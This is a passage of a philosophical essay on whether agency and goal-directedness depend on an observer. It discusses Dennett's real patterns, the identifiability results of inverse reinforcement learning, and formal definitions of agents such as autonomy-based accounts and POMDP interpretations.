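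This shows that the Martians have the concept of an agent, though not that people are agents for them. Dennett concedes that they might fail to recognise us as agents. It also makes step 1 awkward for the Martians, since one Martian could presumably predict another from physics. If that were enough to rule out agency, no Martian would be an agent for any of the colleagues who discuss physics with it.

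A Martian who accepted Nozick's conclusion could reply that it treats its colleagues as agents for convenience, and itself as one because it can't predict its own decision before making it. But that inability would be just another limit on an observer. Agency can be relative to observers even if they have to take a stance, and Dennett himself says that whether they have to depends on their interests.

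### Bars among the dots

Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett tried to say more exactly what kind of thing the Martians would be missing. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points rather than pieces of matter. Such a thing can be well defined without being worth taking seriously. His example is "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which has a precise location but no scientific use.

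He then describes six pictures, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as alternating runs of ten black dots and ten white dots, which would make five black squares, but random noise interfered with the printing. The squares are almost perfect in one frame, but frame F has so much noise that nobody can see them.

Dennett's test for a real pattern compares other descriptions of a frame with its *bit map*, a dot-by-dot list that takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit can be shorter. Each exception takes about 10 bits, enough to pick out one dot from 900, so nine exceptions take only 90 bits. But in frame A a quarter of the dots are wrong, and listing those 225 exceptions would take 2,250 bits, more than the bit map. By that method, frame A has no pattern, although anyone can see the bars.

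A better code solves this problem. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the average number of bits needed to mark each dot as right or wrong is

$$H=\tfrac14\log_2 4+\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac43\approx 0.81$$

This comes to about 730 bits for 900 dots, which leaves about 170 bits, more than enough to describe the bars. If half the dots are wrong, H is 1 and nothing is saved. Dennett's test requires only that a shorter description exist, so someone who knows only the clumsy method is wrong about frame A. Similarly, people would see no bars if the data were written in hexadecimal, but the pattern would still be there.

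The observer may still play a role through the choice of reference machine, since one could design a language in which a single letter stands for frame F. Dennett answers that a description has to belong to a system that can describe every possible frame, and there are too many frames for most of them to have short names. In any language, fewer than one frame in 10<sup>30</sup> can have a description more than 100 bits shorter than its bit map. A large saving is therefore very unlikely to be an accident of the language, unless someone designed the language with that frame in mind.

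More data help too. At the noise level of frame A, the description saves about 0.19 bits per dot, so a frame 10,000 times as large would save about 1.7 million bits. The choice of machine changes the length by at most a constant, so it becomes negligible, unlike in the comparison between agent and device descriptions. With enough data, we can show on any machine that a goal captures a pattern in someone's behaviour, but this does not show that the goal captures it better than the best device description. Dennett never claims that it does, since he allows many real patterns in the same data.

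The stone also passes this test, because "It wants to follow this parabola" is much shorter than a list of the stone's positions. One could say that the stone's wish, like the lost sock centre, exists but is useless. That would make usefulness part of the test again.

### Who sets the price of an error?

The observer also decides how much errors matter. Dennett says that we sometimes want every dot exactly right, sometimes want to know only how much noise there is, and sometimes ignore the noise. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, gives an example using the string 0110111001101110. He adds the length of a description to a penalty for the bits it gets wrong, which for simplicity he sets at one bit per error. The table adds two other penalties and, in the third row, one more description.

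| Description | Errors | Total if errors are free | Total at 1 bit per error | Total at 4 bits per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "01" eight times | 10 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| "01101111" twice | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| "01101110" twice | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The string itself | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

If each error adds one bit, the second row is the best of the three descriptions that Gładziejewski compares. But it takes 4 bits to specify which of sixteen places contains an error, and at that rate the second row is no shorter than the string itself. The description in the third row reproduces the string exactly and is shorter than both. It was available whether or not anyone had thought of it. An observer who doesn't mind errors would still prefer the first row.

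The number of errors in each row is the same for every observer, but the best description depends on how heavily the observer weighs errors. Gładziejewski likewise regards compressibility as a mathematical fact, but says that an agent's goals and limits determine how it trades off lost detail, accuracy and computation.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, draws the more radical conclusion that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He points out that we can write any set of data as the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder. Since the world causes the whole of the data, he argues, it must cause every part. A rule that counted only patterns with less than, say, 10 per cent noise as real would be a convention, and he denies that a convention can tell us what exists. He also rejects compression as a test, because a cause may go on producing the same pattern while changes in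 other causes make a different formula shorter.

McAllister is right about noise, since the program drew bars in frame F as well and Dennett's test can't detect them. But McAllister's conclusion doesn't follow. A till that contains £5 contains £1,000 minus £995, even if nobody ever put £1,000 into it. Something in the world must account for the total, but not for each term in every sum that adds up to it. If McAllister's conclusion were right, the stone's wish would be as real as anyone else's. Agency would then no longer be relative to the observer, but only because everything would be an agent.

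His chapter appears in *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (eds. Millhouse, Petersen and Ross, 2026), the first book devoted to the subject. It covers topics ranging from physics and biological species to economics and large neural networks.

### Two accounts of Ella

Jones and Brown bet on a noisy series of dots. Brown's pattern is more accurate but slower to use, so Jones can make more money by betting more often. Suppose Jones is right two times in three and Brown 19 times in 20. At even odds and a stake of £1, Jones gains 33p per bet on average and Brown 90p, so Jones makes more money if he places three bets for each one of Brown's.

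Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. They agree on most of her beliefs and desires but not all, so they sometimes make different predictions. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better. Dennett replies that Jones may treat this failure as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner. If both do well in the long run and neither can find a pattern in his failures, Dennett says, no deeper fact settles which of them has described her real beliefs, and the choice between their interpretations would be up to the observer.

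This requires Jones and Brown to predict almost equally well. If Brown's log loss were lower by only 0.01 nats per prediction, the odds in his favour after 2,000 predictions would be nearly 500 million to 1. Even if they tie exactly, the average of their forecasts can predict better than either. Suppose Brown twice gives an event a 90 per cent chance, Jones twice gives it 10 per cent, and it happens once. Each loses 2.41 nats, while the average, 50 per cent both times, loses only 1.39. But the average doesn't credit Ella with any single set of beliefs. This fits Dennett's claim that there is no fact about which set she has, but it also means that neither Jones nor Brown has the most predictive interpretation.

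Both men treat Ella as an agent throughout, so their disagreement doesn't show that agency depends on the observer. A footnote in Dennett's paper comes closer to showing this. In it, two people agree exactly on what a machine will do, but they interpret it as running different programs and disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which program it is really running. Ann and Bert were in much the same position, since they agreed on everything the thermostat would do but not on whether it was an agent.

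### Where is the pattern?

One way to argue that agency survives the Martians' predictions is to locate beliefs in the brain. Dennett attributes this view to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour is also present in the brain, as structures in a *language of thought*. On this view, noise in behaviour obscures a pattern that exists in pure form in the brain, just as noise in the frames obscured the program's perfect bars. Martians who examined a brain would find the beliefs there, so a person's agency wouldn't depend on anyone's need for the intentional stance.

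Dennett counters this by producing similar bars through a different process. He starts with dots scattered densely around five vertical lines, with no sharp edges. A small window then lands at random places, and all the dots inside it take the majority colour. After many rounds there are bars with fairly clear edges, although no step specifies bars. Behaviour could likewise show a pattern of beliefs and desires without a matching set of sentences in the brain. In 1981 Dennett thought some version of the language of thought would probably prove correct, but he regarded this as a separate empirical question. On Fodor's view, a discovery about the brain could show that people never had beliefs, however well the intentional stance had always predicted their behaviour.

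At the other extreme, as Dennett describes him, Richard Rorty holds that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders, and that predictions from beliefs may seem to succeed because the people who make them encourage one another. Dennett asks how this would differ from astrology, which also offers its followers a rich system of patterns. He answers that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns, but never by betting on them. Rorty does have a point about people, who make themselves more predictable by keeping promises and explaining themselves. But the intentional stance also helps people design traps for animals, which take no part in this encouragement.

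Paul Churchland, a third philosopher Dennett discusses, accepts that the intentional stance predicts people very well, but he expects neuroscience to find a much better pattern that will replace it. Dennett replies that the more accurate description might take too much work to use. This reply doesn't apply to the Martians, who could use that description without effort.

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers a sealed box of fluid that contains about 10<sup>24</sup> atoms. Martians who could track every atom would never need the concept of a fluid, but nobody concludes that fluids exist only for observers who can't do this. Wallace thinks that even super-scientists who could predict people atom by atom would lack an explanation if they didn't know that the intentional stance allowed much simpler predictions. In his view, if beliefs don't really exist, then neither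 do fluids, atoms or electrons.

This is probably the best general answer to Nozick, because his reasoning would remove almost everything except fundamental physics. But physicists have derived much of the theory of fluids from the theory of atoms, whereas Wallace says that we have at most fragments of such a derivation for thought, and he extends the argument to the mind tentatively. The comparison also doesn't settle whether a system is an agent or a device, since a device description is often above the level of atoms too. For example, neither "it wants the room warm" nor "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes a thermostat in terms of particle physics.

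The biologist Michael Levin treats calling a system an agent as an engineering claim that is relative to an observer. If such a claim is about which methods work best for someone dealing with the system, then Nozick's conclusion is true of the Martians. They could change a broker's mind by moving particles, so they would not need to give him reasons. But giving him reasons would also work, and they could check this.

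One can also ask how much of the pattern the interpreter has to supply. Millhouse (2022), in *Really Real Patterns*, proposes measuring how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. When the pattern is well established in the system, a short program can carry out the interpretation. The chess machine in the Game of Life should pass this test, because a fixed key would translate its gliders into moves, however long the game lasts. Reading a chess game into the movements of a cloud would require a key that contains the game. The test rules out many fanciful agents, although the length of a program again depends on the language it is written in. It doesn't obviously rule out a stone interpreted as wanting to follow a parabola, because its positions are easy to translate into actions and the contrived part is the goal.

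### An interpreter who need not exist

*Interpretivism* is the view that having a belief consists in standing in some relation to an interpreter. In its simplest form, people would believe whatever an interpreter judged that they believed, so the interpreter could never be wrong. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, defends a version in which to believe something is to be *aptly* interpretable as believing it. An actual judgement may then be mistaken, and a person may have beliefs that nobody has discovered. Applied to agency, this means that the Martians' failure to see us as agents would not stop us from being agents, any more than a careless person's failure would.

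Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, describes a priest and a deacon discussing a parishioner with religious doubts. They agree about what she is thinking at each moment, how she feels and how she behaves, but they disagree about how to describe her state of mind. Curry argues that people attribute beliefs by many different standards, and that interpretivists should accept that what someone believes can be indeterminate between interpreters. More computing power wouldn't settle their disagreement, since neither lacks information.

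Byrne (1998), in *Interpretivism*, offers a way to tell whether such a theory needs its interpreter. Some theories mention an ideal interpreter who applies fixed rules to facts about a person. We could state the rules and facts directly and leave the interpreter out, so Byrne denies that these theories are really interpretivist. Dennett's first reply to Nozick is close to such a theory. If we fix a procedure for predicting from goals, a penalty for errors and a required level of success, then any system either reaches that level or doesn't. The Martians could run the same test and would get the same answer as we do. An observer becomes necessary again only if nothing about the system favours one procedure, penalty or level over another.

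## Can behaviour alone show what a system's goal is?

If we can give a system any goal we like, we can always find one that fits its behaviour. Dennett's example in *True Believers* is the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett says that if this makes the lectern an agent, then anything is one.

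Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to it gives us no predictive power "that we did not antecedently have". We already knew what it would do, he adds, and tailored the beliefs and desires to fit.

The remark about what we already had does make the test depend on the observer. A visitor who had never seen furniture, and half expected the lectern to move, would learn something from hearing that it wants to stay where it is, so the lectern would pass the test for this visitor. Nothing would pass for Nozick's Martians.

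The complaint about tailoring doesn't depend on who is looking. We can test a goal chosen to fit some behaviour against behaviour we didn't use to choose it. Suppose someone carries the lectern into the corridor. If it wanted to be at the centre of the civilised world, we would expect it to try to get back, but it stays where it is put. If we then say it wants to be wherever it is, we have tailored the goal again. A dog carried out of the kitchen at dinner time goes straight back in, so we don't have to revise the goal we gave it.

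On one reading, Dennett's test requires successful predictions beyond the data used to choose the goal. How far such predictions can narrow down the goal is partly a mathematical question.

### A reward of zero

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of working out a system's reward function from its behaviour. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation. It is a simple kind of utility function that ignores everything before the present situation. A rational system acts to maximise its total reward over time. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Kalman asked in 1964, before the problem had this name, whether one could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal behaviour, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s.

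Suppose that a system chooses every day between a left-hand and a right-hand button, and always presses the left one. If it is perfectly rational, all we can infer is that

$$R(\text{left})\ge R(\text{right})$$

Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, and so do rewards of 1,000 and −5. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, because if neither button is worth anything, pressing the left one is as good as any other action.

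The same holds for any system in any surroundings. If the reward is zero everywhere, anything the system does is optimal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to Russell (1998) and to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). Ng and Russell call the general problem *degeneracy*, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

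A hypothesis that is consistent with any behaviour usually gives each particular behaviour a low probability, so Bayes' rule favours hypotheses that make the observed behaviour more likely. In the 2018 calculation, an agent chooses with equal probability among its best actions, so an agent with zero reward would press each button half the time. After ten presses on the left, this hypothesis has a likelihood of 1 in 1,024, while the hypothesis that the agent wants to press the left button and always does so has a likelihood of 1. This makes the zero reward easy to reject, but only if a system with no preference chooses at random. It could instead have a fixed habit of pressing the left button, which would also produce ten presses on the left.

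Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by choosing the reward function that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives as widely as possible. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the left button gets 1 and the right button −1. This method selects a single answer, but a system that only slightly preferred the left button would behave the same way.

### What if the system may be irrational?

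So far we have assumed that the system does what is best for it. People often don't, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. Their observer knows the system's entire *policy* π, which is what it would do in every situation, so there is nothing more to learn by watching. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the system's biases:

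$$p(R)=\pi$$

Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour alone is like trying to find two numbers when we know only that their product is 12. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into π. This is true because a planner, which we call p<sub>π</sub>, can ignore the reward and always return π.

They then single out three pairs that produce any policy we like. Let p<sub>g</sub> be the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Let R<sub>π</sub> be the copying goal for π, which gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

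$$p_\pi(0)=\pi,\qquad p_g(R_\pi)=\pi,\qquad (-p_g)(-R_\pi)=p_g(R_\pi)=\pi$$

A small example is a woman who always drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. The table lists these three pairs and one more.

| Planner | Morning reward: coffee / tea | Evening reward: coffee / tea | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the higher reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | She gets what she wants |
| Takes the lower reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | She dislikes what she drinks and always chooses badly |
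| Ignores the reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | She follows a rule and wants nothing |
| Takes the higher reward in the morning, the lower in the evening | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | She always prefers coffee but chooses badly in the evening |

All four rows predict the same drinks forever. The last row resembles how we describe people who regularly let themselves down, so we can't dismiss every unusual planner as a mathematical trick.

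Counting the possible planners also shows how little her behaviour reveals. If each drink at each time of day has a reward of 0 or 1, there are 16 reward functions. There are four policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4<sup>16</sup> planners, or about 4.3 billion. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners assign it the policy we see. An observer who thought all planners equally probable would therefore give her behaviour a likelihood of 1/4 under every reward function and learn nothing about what she wants.

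This matters to anyone choosing drinks for her. Suppose the drink she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. She loses 2 if a helper chooses wrongly, and an average of 1 if the helper tosses a coin. Without some assumption about her planner, no method can guarantee a smaller average loss than tossing a coin. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind, in which no method can rule out a loss at least half as large as the largest possible.

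### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Write K for the length of the shortest program that produces something. Any pair that yields the policy also gives us a program for the policy, since we can run the planner on the reward. To turn this program into the pair (p<sub>π</sub>, 0), we only have to add an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero. If these additions take at most c bits, then

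$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c$$

for every pair that produces the policy, including the one we would consider correct. The same argument works for the other two pairs. Reversing both signs also takes only a few bits, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). In a reasonable language, simplicity hardly distinguishes a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

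Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising computing time doesn't help, since a planner that follows a fixed rule takes no longer to run than the rule itself. Penalising only long reward functions favours the zero reward, and penalising only long planners favours the greedy planner.

However, the inequality only limits how far the odd pairs can fall behind the correct one. With c = 20, the correct pair could still be favoured by up to a million to one. To show that favouring simplicity would lead to the wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need any pair matching human judgements about rationality to be much longer than the shortest one. They call this a conjecture. In support, they point out that such a pair has to include the exact strength of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods,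 and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple way to extract someone's desires from their behaviour.

These arguments make it likely that the correct pair is long. But a full account of what a person would do in every situation is also long, and what matters is the difference in length between the two. If the brain contains something like desires and a faculty that acts on them, the argument leaves open that applying this faculty to the desires is the shortest way to generate the behaviour. In that case, the odd pairs would be slightly longer than the correct one, because they would have to contain it.

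It is also unclear whether the reversed pair is a separate explanation. A program that minimises a loss function can be described as a planner that picks the lowest value of a reward function whose sign is reversed, but we would not say that the program dislikes its results and keeps failing. If "reward" just means whatever the planner pursues, the first two rows of the table are one description in two notations. They differ only if "reward" also means what is good for the woman, which is what someone trying to help her wants to know.

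The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance*, which defends the theorem, similarly distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which people take to predict, from a *preference stance*, which they take to find out what someone wants and provide it. The essay denies that "Agent A has preferences R" is a fact about the world. It attributes people's agreement about one another's desires to a capacity for empathy that they all evolved. To someone with this capacity, "Thor is angry" is a simpler explanation of thunder than electromagnetism, although it would take far longer to spell out for an observer without empathy. Empathy thus works like an instruction built into the reference machine.

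Armstrong and Mindermann call such shared starting points *normative assumptions* and say that people cannot have learned them from observation alone. One example is Dennett's rule that we should attribute to a system the desires it *ought* to have. For people, he begins with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Under that rule, we should believe that the woman dislikes every drink she chooses only if there is a special explanation for it.

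### What do extra assumptions buy?

Some ambiguities are easier to resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only two particular cards could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet, a move that is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large sum, and infer from his confidence that he has the two cards.

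Suppose Alice now sees that Bob's hand is weak. She will match the bet if she wants the money and give up the hand if she wants Bob to win. We can then infer her goal from her choice, but only if she is rational. An Alice who wants the money but always acts against her own interests would also give up the hand.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume rationality throughout and let the observer choose the tasks. In their proof, there are several places, and in each one a person can either stay or leave for a reference place where the reward is zero. The observer offers a payment for staying and sees whether she stays. Suppose that being in a cold room is worth −0.3 to her, but the observer knows only that the value lies between −1 and 1. She leaves when offered nothing, so the value is at most 0. She stays for 0.5, so it is at least −0.5. She leaves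 when offered 0.25, so it is at most −0.25. Each task halves the range, and after ten tasks the observer knows the value to within 0.001. The observer can search for the values of all the places at once.

The observer can also use the payments to infer the sign of the reward, that is, whether the woman likes or dislikes the cold room. An irrational woman who liked the room but always chose the worse option would leave when unpaid, just like a rational woman who disliked it. But a higher payment for staying would give the irrational woman even more reason to leave, so the observer could tell the two apart. This works because the observer has assumed that she likes money. If the irrational woman disliked money, she would behave exactly like the rational woman who likes money and dislikes the cold.

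If someone else chooses the tasks, Amin and colleagues can no longer guarantee that the observer finds the reward, but they can still limit how often it proposes a course of action clearly worse than the person's. If the same task comes up every day, for example, one demonstration is enough, because the observer can copy it without knowing what it is for.

Mistakes can help too. Cao and colleagues consider systems that earn a small bonus for choosing unpredictably, with λ as its size. For a single choice between our two buttons, this gives

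$$\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})}=e^{(R(\text{left})-R(\text{right}))/\lambda}$$

A system that presses the left button 88 per cent of the time values it about 2λ more than the other button. We can infer the strength of the preference from this frequency, whereas a perfectly rational system would press left every time even if its preference were slight. A system with zero reward would press each button equally often. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends results of this kind to other forms of randomness. The extension doesn't cover the ε-greedy rule that Orseau and colleagues use, because the error rate under that rule doesn't depend on the strength of the preference.

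When actions have later consequences, a new ambiguity appears. If someone walks to a café every day, she may like the café or she may like the walk. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy that gives every action some chance, and for *any* function v that says how good it is to be in each situation s, exactly one reward function produces both:

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

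Here T is the probability that action a leads from situation s to situation s′, and γ is the discount factor. With ten situations and four actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy determines only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each situation add up to one, so ten remain free. The popular method of *maximum entropy* inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues show that this amounts to taking v as constant, and so assuming that the system is short-sighted.

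Moving the café next door would show whether she comes for the coffee. Similarly, Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can work out a system's reward function, up to an added constant, from its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience. The reward function has to be the same in both cases, and the observer has to know how the system makes its mistakes.

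Later work has mostly measured how much depends on that last assumption. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out which reward functions remain possible under each common model of behaviour, and how far a system can depart from the model before the inference goes wrong. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for limited data. It avoids the ambiguity by fixing in advance which of the equivalent reward functions to estimate, so the guarantees apply to that function, which may not be the one the system really has.

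Dennett expected a similar narrowing. A simple thermostat's control box could equally well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the box ties its goal to temperature. He then imagines giving it a way to see shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do. Eventually only one interpretation remains in practice, though "never in principle".

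### From which goal to whether there is one

All these results concern which goal a system has, and uncertainty about that need not cast doubt on whether it has one. If the only candidates for Alice's goal are money and Bob's happiness, we can be sure that she has a goal without knowing which it is.

Abel and colleagues go further and conclude that whether a system is *meaningfully* goal-directed depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. They argue from the fact that the zero reward fits every system, and more generally that we can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. This shows that we need a further criterion, because fitting a goal can't distinguish agents if every system fits some goal. But it doesn't show that the criterion is arbitrary, and neither do the theorems about rewards.

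In a single environment, every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability fits some reward function. In two environments, with ten situations and four actions, a pair of policies has 60 free numbers, while a reward function has only 39 once we ignore an added constant. Almost every pair of policies therefore fits no single reward function. This means that requiring the same goal and the same kind of planner in both environments isn't a trivial test, because most conceivable systems fail it. They could pass if the reward were allowed to depend on which environment the system is in, but the same allowance let us attribute to the lectern the goal of being in the corridor.

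Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem bears more directly on whether there is a goal, because one of their pairs has no goal in it. The woman who follows a rule and wants nothing is in effect a device. The same behaviour fits her as well as it fits the woman who gets what she wants, so even a complete record of behaviour can't prove that a system has a goal. But her description can be so short because p<sub>π</sub> may use the shortest program for the policy, whatever that is. If that program works by running a planner on a goal, the goal is still there, inside a planner defined to ignore the reward.

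The theorem alone doesn't show that there is no fact about whether a system has a goal. That conclusion also requires the premise that only a system's behaviour could make it true that it has one. The theorem can't establish this premise, because it takes the policy as its only data. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the details of Alice's algorithm could show what she wants, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. They say it is hard to know what the variables in such an algorithm stand for, especially in a human brain.

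## Can agency be defined without mentioning an observer?

Even if behaviour alone can't prove that a system has a goal, a definition of agency can draw on other facts, such as how the system keeps itself going, what its internal states do, or how it would respond if the world changed. If such a definition works without an observer, two people who know all the facts about a thermostat should agree on whether it is an agent, regardless of what they knew beforehand or how fast they can calculate. Neither should have to make any choices of their own to apply the definition.

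### Systems that keep themselves going

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) define agency by how a system is organised. They require an agent to be an individual, meaning that its own activity sets it apart from its surroundings. It must also be the source of its actions and regulate them by norms, so that an action can go well or badly for the agent itself.

A bacterium that feeds on sugar meets all these conditions. It uses the sugar to rebuild its parts, including the membrane that holds them together. It uses its own energy to swim, which changes what it encounters next. It mostly keeps going while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. If it fails to find enough sugar for long enough, it can no longer rebuild itself and dies.

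On this view, whether a bacterium meets the conditions for agency does not depend on the biologist studying it. A biologist who drew its boundary a millimetre further out would be wrong, because the processes that maintain the bacterium stop at the membrane. Finding sugar counts as success because the bacterium's existence depends on it, whether or not anyone is observing. A thermostat does not meet the conditions, because a factory made its case, someone else chose the setting, and it is no worse off if it lets the room freeze.

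*On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (Moreno, 2018) belongs to the same tradition and considers both natural and artificial agents. The definition allows nonliving agents but excludes any robot that people have to build, charge and repair, even if it plays chess well.

The definition is harder to apply to people than to bacteria. Someone on hunger strike, for example, acts on a norm other than survival. One could say that people also maintain commitments and ways of life, which have their own norms. But then whoever applies the definition has to decide which of a person's habits and commitments count as maintained.

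The requirement that an agent be the source of its actions is also difficult. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that an agent is supposed to make things happen, but the laws of physics seem to determine everything that happens in a volume of space, whether or not it contains a human. He therefore tries to find individuals, actions and perceptions in simple artificial universes that obey the same laws everywhere, such as the Game of Life. He leaves the definition of goals for later.

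Even individuality is hard to define in the Game of Life. Randall Beer worked out the boundary of a glider from the processes that sustain it, much as one would for a bacterium, but he noted that someone has to make further decisions when those processes briefly break down. For example, when two gliders collide and one comes out, most methods don't determine whether it is one of the original two, because they identify the important structures at each time step separately.

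Biehl instead looks for patterns that extend over time as well as space, and counts a pattern as an individual if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To measure this, we divide the pattern into parts and compare the probability of the whole with the product of the parts' probabilities. Suppose two cells are each on half the time, and both are on 40 per cent of the time. Independent cells would both be on 25 per cent of the time, so the pattern "both on" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47 nats. A larger pattern can be divided in many ways, and its score is the lowest that any division gives.

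Biehl remarks that soap bubbles also hold together in this way, so the measure identifies individuals but not which of them are agents. It also requires probabilities. In a deterministic universe such as the Game of Life, these depend on the weights we give to the possible starting arrangements, and the glider does not determine those weights.

### Can we read its states as beliefs?

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from full knowledge of a system's internal workings. They ask whether we can consistently read its internal states as the beliefs of a rational agent, rather than whether treating it as an agent improves anyone's predictions.

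A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden and can change in response to actions. The decision-maker receives inputs that give clues to the state, and rewards that depend on the state and the action. An ideal decision-maker keeps a belief, which gives each possible state a probability, and always takes the best action given that belief.

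To read a system as solving such a problem, we need a dictionary ψ that translates each internal state m into a belief ψ(m). The dictionary has to satisfy two conditions. Whenever an input changes the system's state, the belief for the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief and the input. And the system's output ω(m) must be the best action for the belief, which we write as π*:

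$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m))$$

Suppose a thermostat has two internal states, "last signal cold" and "last signal warm". The hidden state is whether the room is cold, the sensor is never wrong, and the reward is 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone. After a cold signal, it is certain by Bayes' rule that the room is cold, so heating is the best action. After a warm signal, it is certain that the room is warm, so doing nothing is best. Both conditions hold, so by this definition the thermostat and the problem together form an agent.

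But we could also say the hidden state is whether a burglar is in the building. The signal we called "cold" now indicates a burglar, and the output we called "heating" sounds the alarm. The calculations are the same, so this interpretation is also consistent. Biehl and Virgo require consistency but allow all the beliefs in an interpretation to be false, because the hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation and don't have to exist in the physical world.

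Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to the *pair* of a system and a decision problem, so the thermostat with the heating problem is one agent and the thermostat with the burglar problem is another. The two readings therefore don't compete. The 2018 calculation instead treats the thermostat's goal as uncertain, so two goals that fit equally well share the probability between them, as if one of them were the real one. Biehl and Virgo's definition doesn't mention an observer, but somebody still has to choose the problem.

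The test is also very easy to pass. For any deterministic machine, whether a chess program or a falling stone, we can imagine a world whose hidden state copies the machine's state and changes by the same rule. If we also give the machine the copying goal, it is always certain and right, and it always takes the best action.

Some random machines do fail the test. One example is a box that shows a red or a green light at random, whatever its input. Both colours can follow the same state and input, so Bayes' rule assigns the same belief in both cases. That belief has only one best action, but the box can show either colour. The test isn't much use for picking out agents, since it excludes this box but still admits the stone.

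Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one possible formal answer. They say they chose exact Bayesian updating and exact optimality for precision, not because real organisms behave that way. Most people would not count as agents under this definition, because they update their beliefs only roughly.

### One system, several minds

McGregor and colleagues interpret only what a system does in response to its inputs, not its internal states. Their observer, whom they call the theorist, attributes to the system a goal and an environment that it "believes" it is in. The goal is for a certain event, called success, to happen at least once. The theorist may make this attribution if no other behaviour would make success more likely in that environment. The environment may be nothing like the system's real surroundings.

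Every system has at least one permissible attribution, although it may be trivial. For example, if nothing the system does affects its chance of success, then everything it does is optimal. A stricter definition could require the system's behaviour to be the *only* optimal one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that deterministic systems, and only those, meet this requirement. For any deterministic system, we can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible.

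The theorem shows that behaving optimally for some goal is not unique to agents, so we cannot use it to test whether a system is an agent. McGregor and colleagues conclude that their work "calls into question" whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way the 2018 paper proposed.

I think this conclusion is too hasty, because the theorem only shows that an attribution exists. Stating in full "It believes that it must do exactly what it does or fail" takes at least as long as describing the behaviour itself, and the 2018 calculation gives little weight to goals that take long to describe. But this reply brings back the prior, and with it the observer. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank permissible attributions, and they doubt that anyone would usefully explain a real agent by that kind of belief.

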